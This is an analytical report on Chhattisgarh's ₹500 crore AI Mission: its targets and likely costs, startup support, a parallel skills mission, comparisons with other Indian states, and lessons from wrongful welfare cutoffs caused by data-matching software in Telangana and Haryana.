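The central government's India AI Governance Guidelines rest on seven principles, or "sutras", including fairness, accountability and putting people first. The guidelines go beyond data protection and encourage organisations to assess risks, keep humans in control, explain how their systems work and give people a way to complain. They are voluntary, so a resident of Chhattisgarh could not sue a department for ignoring them.

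According to the Press Information Bureau, three national bodies are to support the guidelines: an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute. They could save the state work, for instance by providing test methods that a small IT department would struggle to develop. Chhattisgarh would benefit most from the guidelines by copying the relevant parts into its own policy and contracts, where they would bind departments and suppliers.

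A national AI law may follow. In August 2026 the central government was consulting on a legal instrument for AI and starting to draft one, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Its form and scope were still undecided, so the state would be unwise to wait for it before making its own rules.

### Wrongful denials in Telangana and Haryana

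An ordinary data-matching system has gone wrong in Telangana, which borders Chhattisgarh to the south. The state's Samagra Vedika software links records from many government databases to build a profile of each resident. The databases have no common identifier for everyone, so the software uses names, addresses and similar details to infer whether two records belong to the same person. The food department used the results to find households too well off for subsidised rations.

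In one case, a poor family in Hyderabad lost its subsidised food because the software confused Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav and the researcher Divij Joshi reported the case for Al Jazeera in January 2024. They found that Telangana had cancelled more than 18.6 lakh ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, without giving notice.

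The state government at first maintained that the cancelled cards were fraudulent and that removing them had saved a lot of money. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered it to recheck them in the field. By July that year, officials had processed 205,734 requests for review and found 15,471 of the households (7.5%) eligible.

That percentage may not hold for all 18.6 lakh cards. Eligible families had more reason to apply for a review, which would make the true rate lower, but some wrongly excluded families will have moved, died or never heard of the review. Some cancellations also did not come from the software. Still, by the state's count, more than 15,000 households had lost food they were entitled to.

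Haryana, in northern India, had a much higher error rate. It stopped old-age pensions based on its Family ID database, which listed some living people as dead. In September 2022, Dhuli Chand, aged 102, rode through Rohtak in a mock wedding procession to prove he was alive. In August 2023 the government told the state assembly that it had stopped 63,353 pensions because of the database, and that 44,050 of those pensioners, about 70%, had turned out to be eligible. It said it had corrected most of the records and restored the payments, according to a second Al Jazeera article.

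Most of Chhattisgarh's promised safeguards would not have prevented either failure. Data security rules would not have helped, because nobody broke into the systems. Privacy rules might have limited which databases Telangana could combine, but the DPDP Act gives states broad permission to reuse data for benefits. The Act's accuracy duty comes closest to covering these failures, since a record that lists a rickshaw puller as the owner of somebody else's car is inaccurate. But the duty does not start until May 2027, and the fraud exemption might remove it.

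An accuracy audit would have caught the errors in the Telangana and Haryana systems, though both would have passed a security audit. If Telangana had sent someone to 1,000 randomly chosen flagged households before cancelling any cards, then at an error rate of 7.5% the visits would have found about 75 mistakes, enough to put the true rate between roughly 6% and 9%. In Haryana, a hundred phone calls would probably have been enough to stop the programme.

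An audit can identify a bad system, but it doesn't protect a family that a fairly good system misjudges. To protect such families, a department has to tell people what it has on record about them before it stops a payment, give them time to object, and have an official review their evidence. Bee's family, for example, could have answered a letter about a car in a few minutes.

Chhattisgarh has not announced any plan to use AI to remove people from welfare lists. But it has a data exchange that would make matching records easy, a tight budget, and large cash schemes where it could look for savings. Mahtari Vandan's budget alone covers about 68 lakh women at ₹1,000 a month each, so a system that wrongly cut off 1% of them would affect 68,000. The safeguards officials listed in July do not include advance notice or a human check. The state can still add both to its AI policy, and they would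 cost little compared with the software.

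## The cabinet decision of 5 August 2026 and what ₹500 crore can buy

The Chhattisgarh cabinet approved the AI Mission and six other proposals on 5 August 2026. Chief Minister Sai chaired the meeting at Mahanadi Bhavan, the state secretariat in Nava Raipur, and Deputy Chief Minister Sao briefed reporters afterwards. Ministers also approved discounted land for a factory where the state-owned company BEML will make earth-moving equipment, software for managing public works, and looser rules for a village roads scheme. The other three proposals covered a ₹15 crore grant from the Asian Development Bank to help carry out the state's long-term development plan, the new payment system for state schemes, and a state guarantee for up to ₹200 crore of bonds from the state's power generation company.

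According to Outlook Business, Sao said the mission would make Chhattisgarh a "responsive, innovation-driven and future-ready digital state". Patrika's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Meeting* (2026), published that afternoon, has almost the same phrase in Hindi, as does the news agency IANS's report in English. All three reports probably drew on one government release. Patrika's headline mentioned the BEML factory and the public works software but left out the AI Mission, which led the English-language reports.

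### The targets

The mission will run for five years with an outlay of ₹500 crore. In that time the state intends to:

- set up 100 AI data labs
- set up five Centres of Excellence
- support more than 300 AI startups
- give AI training to 6 lakh (600,000) students
- give AI training to 1.5 lakh (150,000) government employees
- develop more than 50 AI-based services

Reports differ a little on the last target. Outlook Business reports that Sao promised "AI-enabled public services", which suggests services that residents would use. Patrika and IANS describe services that make the government's own work easier. Under the latter wording, a tool that drafts letters for officials would count towards the 50 even if no resident saw it.

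All six targets measure what the state will provide. A lab counts once it opens, even if few students use it, and a startup counts once it receives support, even if it closes a year later. The cabinet set no target for jobs, surviving companies or faster services.

Other governments have set some targets of that kind. Madhya Pradesh wants 50,000 AI-linked jobs and 500 startups, according to *Madhya Pradesh Launches AI Mission to Transform Governance and Economy*. Delhi's government expects two new AI centres to create more than 1,000 jobs in four years, according to Elets eGov's *Delhi to set up 2 AI Centres of Excellence targeting 100 startups* (2026).

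Job targets are hard to verify because almost any office job can be called "AI-linked", and a government can rarely show that its programme created the job. Chhattisgarh could have added some modest measures that are nearly as easy to check as the number of labs, such as the share of trainees who pass a test, the share of startups still in business after three years, and the number of days an application takes before and after a department adds AI. The last should be easy to measure, since the Seva Setu portal already tracks applications and must have their dates.

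### What the announcement left out

Sao did not explain how the state will divide the ₹500 crore among the six targets, so startups, for example, could get a tenth of the money or a third. The central government published a split by component for the IndiaAI Mission, which shows its priorities.

The mission also has no yearly milestones. Spread evenly, its targets would come to 20 labs, one centre, 60 startups, 150,000 trainees and ten services a year. It will presumably start more slowly than that, but without an official schedule, the state could open ten labs by March 2028 and still describe the mission as on track.

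The announcement also had no rules for choosing the colleges, startups and suppliers. If the state spread the 100 labs evenly over its 33 districts, each would get about three. If it chose the colleges best able to run a lab, most would probably go to Raipur and the other large towns, and students in the tribal south would get few. Either choice is defensible, but an even spread would probably cost more per student.

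Sao did not name an evaluator for the mission, and the reports of the briefing do not mention the AI policy and technical audits that officials promised in July.

Gaps like these are normal on the day of a cabinet decision, because departments usually set out such details later in a scheme order and guidelines. The press reports don't mention either document. Similarly, the central government was still consulting on how to support startups in December 2024, nine months after it approved the IndiaAI Mission, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament.

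The missing split is harder to excuse, because the finance department should have seen some costing before the cabinet met. The split may be missing because officials did not start from costs. The February budget speech had promised ₹100 crore a year before there were any targets, so the IT department probably took ₹500 crore as given and then looked for round numbers that would fit.

### Reactions

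The approval seems to have caused little public argument. Outlook Business and IANS quote only the government. Congress, the state's main opposition party, does not appear to have criticised the mission since the cabinet approved it, and independent experts do not seem to have commented on the targets.

The state has continued to promote the mission. In September, Dhananjay Rathore, a joint director in its public relations department, published *एआई क्षेत्र में नई उड़ान भरने को तैयार छत्तीसगढ़* (2026), roughly "Chhattisgarh ready for a new flight in AI". He wrote that the government was linking AI with new opportunities for development, employment and good governance, and he still used the February name, Chief Minister AI Mission. Because Rathore's job is to publicise the government's work, the article is evidence of what the state wants people to expect. That includes employment, though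 the cabinet set no target for it.

The lack of criticism is not surprising, because the mission takes nothing away from anyone, costs very little relative to the state budget, and the state has not yet named any colleges or companies that people could object to. Criticism is more likely once the state publishes a list of lab sites or awards a large contract.

### A worked example

The state has not published its costs, so the table below uses illustrative ones. The first two columns of figures are based entirely on assumptions. The third uses costs from comparable Indian schemes for labs, centres and startups, and the lower assumption for training and services. Amounts are in ₹ crore, with unit costs in brackets.

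| | Lower costs | More support per trainee and startup | Documented costs where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 trainees | 75 (₹1,000) | 150 (₹2,000) | 75 (₹1,000, assumed) |
| 300 startups | 60 (₹20 lakh) | 150 (₹50 lakh) | 92 (₹30.6 lakh) |
| 100 labs | 100 (₹1 crore) | 100 (₹1 crore) | 69 (₹69 lakh) |
| 5 centres | 100 (₹20 crore) | 100 (₹20 crore) | 100 (₹20 crore) |
| 50 services | 100 (₹2 crore) | 100 (₹2 crore) | 100 (₹2 crore, assumed) |
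| Total | 435 | 600 | 436 |
| Left from ₹500 crore | 65 | −100 | 64 |

At the lower costs, the state could meet every target and have ₹65 crore left, or ₹13 crore a year, for staff, audits and other running costs. If it spent ₹2,000 on each trainee and ₹50 lakh on each startup, it would exceed the outlay by ₹100 crore before paying anyone to manage the mission.

The documented costs give almost the same total as the lower assumptions, but only by coincidence, because the labs cost less than assumed and the startups cost more. The total still suggests that the targets are affordable, as long as training and services are cheap.

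#### Labs

The lab figure is the most reliable. It is the national rate of ₹68.98 lakh over three years, which covers setting up and running a lab (Bose, 2025, *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities*). Most of the state's labs would presumably also be in institutions that already have a room and electricity.

Chhattisgarh's mission lasts five years, so a lab that opens early will need more than three years of funding. Extending the national rate to five years gives ₹1.15 crore per lab, which is probably too high because it pays for much of the equipment twice. The cost of 100 labs should therefore be between ₹69 crore and ₹115 crore, depending mostly on how quickly they open.

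#### Centres of Excellence

A centre costs ₹20 crore in two recent examples, Delhi's pair of centres and the two planned in Kerala. Kerala's state government plans a centre for AI in biology in Kochi and a general one at a university in Thiruvananthapuram, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Kerala to host two AI CoE under India AI Mission* (2026).

All four belong to the national scheme for 58 centres. In Delhi, the national IT ministry will pay 40% of the cost, the Delhi government 40%, and companies or universities 20%. On those terms, a centre would cost Chhattisgarh ₹8 crore. If two of its five centres came under the national scheme and Chhattisgarh paid for the other three alone, its bill would fall from ₹100 crore to ₹76 crore. The ₹24 crore saved would pay for about 35 more labs at the national rate.

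A centre can also cost far more. The central government approved ₹990 crore for three national AI centres, for health care, farming and sustainable cities, according to the Ministry of Education's *Shri Dharmendra Pradhan announces 3 Centres of Excellence in AI* (2024). That is ₹330 crore each, or two-thirds of Chhattisgarh's outlay. So the state's five centres will have to be small, closer to a startup hub with some training rooms than to a major research institute.

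#### Startups

A national scheme for technology startups in smaller cities has ₹490 crore over five years to help about 1,600 companies, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025). This is about ₹30.6 lakh per company. A startup may receive less, because the scheme works through 65 agencies that presumably have their own costs.

This one scheme has almost as much money as Chhattisgarh has for its labs, centres, training, startups and services combined. But the state could meet its startup target with very little money, because the announcement does not define "support", and a desk and some mentoring might qualify. At the subsidised national rate for AI chips, the ₹20 lakh assumed in the first column would rent three or four GPUs for a year, which would be useful for adapting an existing model but far too few for building a large one.

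#### Training

The training cost is the weakest part of the example because comparable schemes have not published a cost per trainee. Skill Reporter describes "AI to be Aware", a 15-hour national online course for very large numbers of people, including those in non-technical jobs, but gives no price.

A rough calculation suggests that ₹1,000 a person is reasonable for a short classroom course. A class of 30 would have ₹30,000, enough for six days if a trainer and a room cost ₹5,000 a day. The 15-hour course would take about three days in a classroom and cost ₹500 a person. It would cost much less online, where each extra learner adds almost nothing to the total.

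Six lakh students across 100 labs is 6,000 per lab. If the average lab has 30 seats and is open for four years of the mission, it would need to take in a new group about every week to teach them all. Most students will therefore get either a very short course or one that doesn't involve a lab.

#### Services

No comparable scheme gives a usable price for an AI-based public service. A chatbot that answers questions about pension rules might cost a few lakh rupees, while a system that reads scanned land records in several scripts could cost many crores.

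By August, 20 of the 62 prototypes from all the national contests had come into use. At that rate, Chhattisgarh would need about 155 prototypes to get 50 working services, and ₹100 crore would allow about ₹65 lakh for each, with nothing left to run the successful ones. In one of the contests, IndiaAI shortlisted 30 AI tools for pilots with public bodies and then chose five for use across the country, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. That ratio overstates the failure rate, because the plan was to pick one winner in each of five sectors.

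The target is easier to meet than that, though, because it only requires the state to "develop" services. It is also unclear what counts as one service. Seva Setu has 564 services. If CHiPS built a single tool that checks forms for missing documents and added it to 50 of them, the state could declare the target met. That might be a better use of money than 50 separate projects, since one tool is easier to test and maintain.

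#### What the example leaves out

The table may overstate the cost, because some of the targets overlap. Delhi expects its two centres to support nearly 100 startups and train more than 7,000 people. At that rate, five centres would support about 250 of the 300 startups Chhattisgarh is aiming for. If the state counts those startups towards its target, it would need separate support for only 50 more, and the total in the last column would fall to about ₹360 crore. The labs' running costs also already include some of the students' training.

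On the other hand, the table makes no allowance for price rises or for the budget overruns common in government software. It also stops in 2031. After that, the labs will need new computers and the services will still need hosting and repairs, so either the IT department's ordinary budget will have to grow or some labs and services will close.

### Numbers reached and depth of support

Because the outlay is fixed, the more people the state reaches, the less it can spend on each. This is most noticeable in training, where every extra ₹1,000 per trainee costs ₹75 crore, more than the ₹65 crore left over in the first column. An extra ₹10 lakh per startup costs ₹30 crore, and an extra ₹1 crore per service costs ₹50 crore.

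The state could afford the second column without cutting the labs, centres, startups or services only if it trained 250,000 people instead of 750,000. Alternatively, it could keep all the trainees and drop the five centres. Either way, it would still have no money for running costs.

Officials are unlikely to do either, because the cabinet's targets all measure how much the state provides. An official can meet the target of training 150,000 people a year with a short online course. Spending the same money to teach 15,000 people to build and test software would leave the official 90% short, even if those 15,000 were the only ones who could use what they learned at work. If costs rise, the state will probably shorten the courses and shrink the grants before it lowers any target.

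A short course may be enough for most clerks and school pupils, who don't need to train a model. They need to know what a chatbot is good for, when it is likely to be wrong, and what not to paste into it, which they could learn in a few hours.

The state could also meet the target and still train some people properly by spending more on them than on the rest. For example, giving 700,000 people an online course at ₹100 each and 50,000 people several weeks of teaching at ₹10,000 each would cost ₹57 crore, ₹18 crore less than spending ₹1,000 on everyone.

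## Support for startups and the second ₹500 crore mission, September 2026

The cabinet did not define "support" for the more than 300 AI startups. These startups could also get help from the state's separate startup policy, in place since February 2026, and from a second ₹500 crore mission, for startups and job skills, which the state approved in September. It may become hard to tell which programme helped which company.

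### What a startup could get

The July plan, as Patrika reported it, offers four kinds of help: seed funding, cloud computing, datasets, and links with industry and universities.

Seed funding pays for a first product before a company has customers or investors. The state's startup policy caps its seed funding at ₹10 lakh, enough to pay two junior programmers ₹40,000 a month each for about a year. Officials have not said whether the AI Mission would give startups grants, loans they must repay, or investments in exchange for part of the company.

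Startups usually receive cloud computing support as credit to spend with an approved provider. This helps companies that train or adapt their own models most, although they can already rent GPUs at the subsidised national rate. Companies that build apps on somebody else's model mainly pay the model's owner for each use, so GPU credit would do little for them. About half of Chhattisgarh's AI startups build applications, according to The Hitavada's *AI start ups double up in State in one year* (2026). A voucher that covered both GPU rental and model usage fees would help more of the state's startups.

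Datasets might be the most valuable item, because the state has information that companies cannot buy elsewhere, such as crop surveys and land records. It could also commission recordings of Gondi and Halbi speech, which developers of voice tools lack. But officials would first have to remove personal details, check the data for errors and settle the terms of use, which requires skilled staff more than money.

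Links with industry can bring a startup its first customer. A steel plant or a coal mine could let a startup test its software on real machines, and a university could supply graduates and specialist advice. The government could be a customer too, since it wants more than 50 AI-based services. Tenders often exclude young firms by requiring past experience and a minimum turnover, but Chhattisgarh had relaxed both conditions for startups by 2018, according to Startup India, the central government's startup programme. There is no sign that the AI Mission will reserve any of its services for local companies.

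The state does not appear to have published an amount, eligibility rule or application process for any of the four. For now, a founder in Raipur would have to apply under the startup policy.

### How many AI startups there are

The central government had recognised 2,245 startups in Chhattisgarh by the end of 2025, out of 207,135 nationally, according to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Start-ups in India* (2026), a reply to Parliament. The state has about 2% of India's people but 1.1% of its recognised startups. This is normal for the region, though. Chhattisgarh has about as many startups per person as Odisha and considerably more than Jharkhand, based on population at the last census.

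Few of the state's startups work on AI. The Hitavada reported that the state's single-window system, its online office for business approvals, listed 36 active AI startups in 2024 and 75 in 2025. Food processing companies make up around 40% of registered startups. Ranjeet Choudhary, a startup specialist quoted in the same article, said most startup activity was still in Raipur and should spread to smaller and tribal districts.

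So the AI Mission aims to support four times as many AI startups as the state had last year. If the number of startups keeps rising by 39 a year, as it did in 2025, there will be about 290 when the mission ends in 2031, and the state would have to support practically all of them. If the number keeps doubling, there will be 300 by the end of 2027. Growth will probably fall somewhere in between, since doubling from 36 is much easier than doubling from 150.

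Chief Minister Sai's wider goal gives another way to check the figure. He wants 5,000 startups by 2030, according to Prokerala's *Chhattisgarh CM Vishnu Deo Sai eyes 5,000 startups by 2030* (2026). If that is a total, the state needs about 550 new ones a year. The central government recognised 237 there in 2022 and 362 in 2023, according to figures reproduced by the Bombay Chamber. And even with 5,000 startups, 300 would be 6% of them, while AI companies are now roughly 3%. (The 3% compares a state register with a national one, so it is only approximate.)

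A broad definition of "AI startup" could make the target much easier to meet. Many software companies now use AI in their products, and a promised grant would encourage more of them to call themselves AI startups. Abhijeet Sharma, a consultant to the single-window system, told The Hitavada that the central government had extended the eligibility period for AI startups from 10 to 20 years and raised their revenue limit to ₹300 crore. If Chhattisgarh adopted those limits, an established firm with hundreds of employees could qualify as a startup.

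Without such loose definitions, the state would find it very hard to give substantial funding to 300 separate companies whose main product depends on AI, and it might have to attract some of them from elsewhere.

### What the startup policy already offers

The cabinet approved the Chhattisgarh Innovation and Startup Promotion Policy 2025–30 on 4 February 2026, three weeks before the budget speech. Only startups that the state itself recognises can use it. Siidiquie, in *Chhattisgarh Startups to Receive Major Boost*, lists these main benefits:

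- seed funding of up to ₹10 lakh for a company with a proof of concept, to build a basic version of its product
- a ₹100 crore capital fund
- a ₹50 crore credit risk fund, which guarantees bank loans of up to ₹1 crore without collateral
- a subsidy of up to 75% of loan interest for five years, capped at ₹50 lakh
- a rent subsidy for three years
- for companies with more than ten permanent jobs, up to ₹6,000 a month for each woman employed and ₹5,000 for each man

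A company employing six women and six men could get up to ₹66,000 a month from the last item alone, or nearly ₹8 lakh a year. An AI startup that used several of these benefits might receive more than the ₹20 lakh assumed in the lower estimate of the AI Mission's costs, at no cost to the Mission.

Accounts of the capital fund differ. Siidiquie writes that it will invest through private funds registered with SEBI, India's markets regulator. According to The Hitavada, it offers 50% matching grants to startups that have already raised money from such funds. In both accounts, a startup can get money from the capital fund only if private investors back it.

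Chhattisgarh has announced startup funds before. In February 2018 it launched a ₹10 crore angel fund alongside 36INC, a state-backed incubator (a place that gives young companies desks, advice and contacts) with more than 40,000 square feet of space. A 2019 policy run by CHiPS offered companies in the state incubator interest-free loans of up to ₹50 lakh, repayable within three years, according to Startup India's *Chhattisgarh state policy*. In its 2024–30 industrial policy, the state then promised a ₹50 crore startup fund and a ₹50 crore credit risk fund. The credit risk fund in the February 2026 policy is the same size and had not yet been created, so it is probably the same promise again.

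There is little evidence of actual payments. Startup India's *States' Startup Ecosystem Ranking* assessed Chhattisgarh's work between January 2023 and November 2024. More than 730 startups had registered on the state portal, but the state documented supporting only "5+" in its priority sectors and connecting "10+" with investors. It was at or below the 21st percentile of its group of states in four of the six areas assessed, and the report advised it to set up and expand seed and venture funds. The ranking relied entirely on documents the state submitted, so poor paperwork may explain part of the result.

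Under the state's 2024–30 industrial policy, an incubator in a divisional headquarters can get ₹5 lakh a year for running costs, and one elsewhere can get up to ₹3 lakh. That would barely cover one manager's salary. The state has also approved ₹5 crore for student startups and an innovation hub called i-Hub Chhattisgarh, according to Chhattisgarh Top News' *Sai Govt Approves Rs 5 Crore for Student Startup and Innovation*.

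National money has mostly gone elsewhere. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry's figures for Chhattisgarh show:

| National scheme | Years | Amount in Chhattisgarh | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed fund, approved for startups | 2021–25 | ₹2.7 crore | 0.5% |
| Investment by government-backed venture funds | 2021–25 | ₹66.2 crore | 0.3% |
| Guaranteed loans | 2023–25 | ₹0.65 crore | 0.1% |

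Chhattisgarh has 1.1% of the country's recognised startups but received less than half its proportional share of each. Of the ₹66.2 crore, ₹50 crore came in 2024, possibly from one or two large deals.

At ₹20 lakh each, 300 AI startups would get ₹60 crore from the AI Mission, more than 20 times what the national seed fund approved for all kinds of startups in the state over five years. The state would need many more good applicants than it has had so far, and people able to judge them. It would probably do better to provide ordinary seed money through the startup policy and use the AI Mission for computing and data, which the policy does not seem to cover.

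### The Startup and NIPUN Mission

The cabinet approved the Chief Minister Startup and NIPUN Mission on 9 September 2026. "Nipun" is Hindi for "skilled", and NIPUN stands for New Age Industrial Preparedness for Upskilling New Generation Youth, according to The Pioneer's *Chhattisgarh cabinet approves Rs 500 crore startup mission, export policy* (2026). The mission will have ₹500 crore over five years, which is again the minimum that the February budget speech promised.

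It has four main parts. Entrepreneurship development centres in all 33 districts will help people develop a business idea and take it to market. A hundred emerging technology labs will give young people practical experience, and five industry excellence centres will connect companies with colleges and trainees. The NIPUN Job Engine is meant to link training to vacancies.

An official of the state's Industries Department explained the Job Engine to ANI. An employer says what workers it needs, such as 500 people with a certain skill. The state then arranges the training, matches the trainees with the employer and helps them into formal jobs. The official said the mission would judge its success partly by how many trainees found work. This is a better measure than the AI Mission's count of people trained, though the official gave no target.

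The design depends on employers knowing what they will need by the time a course ends and then hiring the trainees. The reports mention no commitment from employers to hire them.

The district centres would take startup support beyond Raipur, as Ranjeet Choudhary had urged in April. They will have few AI companies to help at first. Last year's 75 AI startups average about two per district, and many districts probably have none. In a town with no technology companies, it makes more sense for a centre to help people start food processing or repair businesses.

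### The two missions compared

The finance minister announced the two missions separately in February, and their contents differ more than their headline numbers do.

| | AI Mission | Startup and NIPUN Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approval | 5 August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Outlay | ₹500 crore over five years | ₹500 crore over five years |
| Department | IT department | Apparently the Industries Department |
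| Labs | 100 AI data labs | 100 emerging technology labs |
| Larger centres | 5 Centres of Excellence | 5 industry excellence centres |
| District centres | None announced | 33 |
| Startups | More than 300, in AI | No number reported |
| Training | 600,000 students and 150,000 government employees | Linked to employers' needs, no number reported |
| Public services | More than 50 | None announced |

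Each mission may have five centres because Chhattisgarh has five administrative divisions. Apna Chhattisgarh, a local news site, reported in November that the AI Mission's centres are to go to Raipur and other divisions. The choice of 100 labs is harder to explain.

#### What the state could count twice

The two sets of labs overlap in subject. ANI lists AI and machine learning first among the subjects the emerging technology labs could cover, ahead of connected devices, data analytics, virtual reality, blockchain and financial technology. An AI data lab mostly needs ordinary computers and a good connection. An emerging technology lab would also need equipment such as sensors and headsets, so one college room could easily serve as both.

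It is unclear from reports of the two announcements whether the missions will share labs, centres or startups. The state could count some of them twice, but there is no evidence that it plans to.

Sharing rooms would be sensible because using 50 rooms for both missions would save roughly ₹35 crore to ₹58 crore, at the estimated cost of ₹69 lakh to ₹115 lakh per AI lab. The state should then report 150 labs, but it could be tempted to report 200. A public list with each lab's address and the mission that paid for it would let anyone check the count.

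The centres could also be counted twice because the National Institute of Technology (NIT) Raipur has several new ones of its own. According to Apna Chhattisgarh, central minister G. Kishan Reddy opened seven centres of excellence there in early November, in fields from AI to space research and tribal health. About a week later, the outlet also reported, Sai laid the foundation stone of another, an ₹88.76 crore building with seven laboratories, including one for AI. It will cost more than four times as much as the ₹20 crore centres planned in Delhi and Kerala. Neither mission seems to have claimed any of the NIT Raipur centres so far. If the AI Mission did, it could reach a fifth or more of its target without building anything.

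Startups are the easiest to count more than once. One company could legitimately get seed money under the startup policy, advice from a district centre and computing credit from the AI Mission. Each programme could honestly include that company in its results, but adding the three totals would count it three times. To prevent this, the departments would need a common company identifier, which the state's recognition process could supply.

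### Whether public money helps startups

Official Indian figures mostly show how much money a scheme approved, not what the companies would have done without it. Closure figures also show little, because a company can stop trading for years before anyone strikes it off the register. By November 2025, 64 of Chhattisgarh's recognised startups, about 3%, had formally closed, according to the Lok Sabha (2025), the lower house of Parliament.

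A proper test compares funded companies with similar ones that were not funded. The economist David McKenzie did this in Nigeria, where the government ran a national business plan competition and chose some winners by lottery from the semi-finalists. Winners received about $50,000 each, several times Chhattisgarh's maximum seed funding. McKenzie's 2017 paper found that they were more likely to start a business and keep it going, and had higher sales and profits. Winning raised their chance of employing ten or more people by over 20 percentage points.

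Sabrina Howell, also in 2017, studied US Department of Energy grants for energy technology. Officials had ranked the applicants, so Howell could compare companies just above and just below the cut-off, which should have been about equally good. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes, which Chhattisgarh's seed funding is also meant to do.

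Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee used a similar cut-off in a 2018 study of Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives founders cash and shared office space. They found no evidence that the cash and office space alone improved a company's performance. Companies that also received structured business training and regular progress reviews did better.

These results come from other countries, and none of the programmes was for AI companies. Still, they give some reason to favour fewer, larger grants, awarded by competition and combined with demanding training, over light support for everyone. A target of 300 companies encourages officials to spread support thinly.

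Chhattisgarh could run the same kind of test cheaply by scoring every applicant, keeping the scores and following up both the winners and those who narrowly missed out. The test would only work if the state rejected some reasonable applicants. With 75 AI startups and 300 places to fill, it may have too few reasonable applicants to reject any.

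## How the plan compares with those of other Indian states

Chhattisgarh approved its mission while other states were making similar decisions. The cabinets of Haryana, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh have approved AI programmes, and Madhya Pradesh has announced one. All five states borrowed much of their programmes' structure from the IndiaAI Mission, so the lists of activities are similar. Their budgets and training targets differ a lot.

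### The other programmes in order of date

Haryana was the earliest of the five. Its 2025-26 budget promised AI hubs in Gurugram and Panchkula to train over 50,000 professionals, according to PRS Legislative Research. On 5 May 2025 the cabinet approved a three-year project costing ₹474.39 crore. The Week's *Haryana cabinet approves Rs 474 cr AI Development project* (2025) reports that the World Bank is to provide 70% of the money and the state 30%. The training target has since risen to more than 100,000.

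Chief Minister Mohan Yadav announced Madhya Pradesh's AI mission at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to the state's release, carried in Asianet Newsable's *Madhya Pradesh to launch State AI Mission for governance, and growth* (2026), the state would pull together its existing AI projects in 2026-27, extend them across departments in 2027-28 and make AI a routine part of government from 2028. The Free Press Journal's *State AI Mission To Be Launched Shortly, Says CM Mohan Yadav* (2026) reports that Yadav told ministers on 23 March that the mission would launch soon. No cabinet approval or total outlay seems to have followed.

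Madhya Pradesh has instead funded related work under other names. In June its cabinet approved ₹235.63 crore over five years for IT consultants and for training officials, partly in AI, according to The Hitavada's *Rs 13,800 crore for Metro, tech innovation, farmers* (2026). In July it added ₹110 crore for digital tools, including AI-based analysis and WhatsApp chatbots, according to ANI's *MP Cabinet OKs Rs 2,480 Cr for Infrastructure, Irrigation* (2026).

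On 29 April 2026, Maharashtra, which has the largest economy of any Indian state, approved an AI policy with targets for 2031. The policy proposes a Maharashtra AI Mission to carry it out, according to News On AIR.

Uttar Pradesh's cabinet approved its mission on 9 October, two months after Chhattisgarh's. The state plans an AI centre in each of its 75 districts and more than 200 skill labs in colleges and vocational institutes, according to Jagran's *यूपी के सभी जिलों में खुलेंगे AI सेंटर*.

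| | Haryana | Madhya Pradesh | Maharashtra | Chhattisgarh | Uttar Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Cabinet, May 2025 | Announced February 2026 | Cabinet, April 2026 | Cabinet, August 2026 | Cabinet, October 2026 |
| Period | 2025–28 | Five years | To 2031 | Five years | Three years for the announced outlay |
| Outlay | ₹474 crore | None reported | Total not reported; ₹250 crore for a startup fund | ₹500 crore | ₹2,000 crore announced, ₹225 crore budgeted |
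| Outlay per resident per year | ₹62 | – | ₹4, startup fund only | ₹39 | ₹33 |
| People to train | Over 100,000 | No number reported | 200,000 | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| Startups | Over 100 | Over 500 | 5,000, including other small firms | Over 300 | At least 100 |
| Centres and labs | 2 hubs | University centres, no number reported | 6 Centres of Excellence | 5 Centres of Excellence, 100 labs | 75 district centres, over 200 labs |
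| Governing body | Special purpose vehicle | None reported | Maharashtra AI Mission (proposed) | IT department and steering committee | Independent society under the IT department |
| Safe use | Ethical governance is one of five pillars | "Mandatory" standards announced | Ethical framework planned | AI policy and audits promised | Checks before use and human oversight planned |

Each per-resident figure is the outlay divided by the number of years it covers and by the state's population in the 2011 census, which was 25.4 million for Haryana, 112.4 million for Maharashtra, 25.5 million for Chhattisgarh and 199.8 million for Uttar Pradesh. All four populations have grown since, so the true figures are lower. Chhattisgarh's is about ₹32 at its present population.

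### Whose money the outlays include

Haryana has the largest outlay per resident, but most of the money comes from the World Bank. The state's own 30% is about ₹19 per resident per year, half of Chhattisgarh's figure. The World Bank usually supports Indian states through loans, so Haryana may have to repay much of the rest. Haryana's two hubs are also planned under the IndiaAI Mission, which could bring in central government funding.

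The ₹10,000 crore in Deccan Chronicle's *Maharashtra Clears ₹10,000 Cr AI Policy* is the investment Maharashtra hopes to attract, not state spending, so it doesn't show that the programme is 20 times as large as Chhattisgarh's. The only state contribution with a specified amount is ₹250 crore, half of a ₹500 crore startup fund, according to Particle.news' *Maharashtra Cabinet Backs AI Policy 2026, Rs 12,303-Crore Green Energy Plan*. The total cost to the state must be higher, since it has also promised subsidies, computing and six centres.

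Uttar Pradesh's total is the least certain. The stockbroker Angel One reports that Chief Minister Yogi Adityanath announced ₹2,000 crore over three years, but accounts of the October approval mention only a budget provision of ₹225 crore. That provision amounts to ₹11 per resident and, if it covers one year, is about a third of an even annual share of the ₹2,000 crore. The Free Press Journal reports a separate ₹368 crore for Lucknow's planned AI City, and it is unclear whether the ₹2,000 crore includes it.

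On these figures, Chhattisgarh has probably promised more of its own money per resident than any of the other states compared. This ranking is uncertain because Maharashtra's spending is mostly unknown and Madhya Pradesh's is spread across ordinary IT schemes. Chhattisgarh also has related spending outside its AI mission, such as on the Startup and NIPUN Mission.

### Computing or training

Chhattisgarh wants to train the equivalent of 2.9% of its 2011 population, compared with about 0.4% for Haryana, 0.25% for Uttar Pradesh and 0.2% for Maharashtra. Even if the states spent their whole outlays on training, Chhattisgarh would have about ₹6,700 per trainee, Uttar Pradesh ₹40,000 and Haryana ₹47,000. Chhattisgarh therefore probably plans much shorter courses, unless it has found a much cheaper way to teach.

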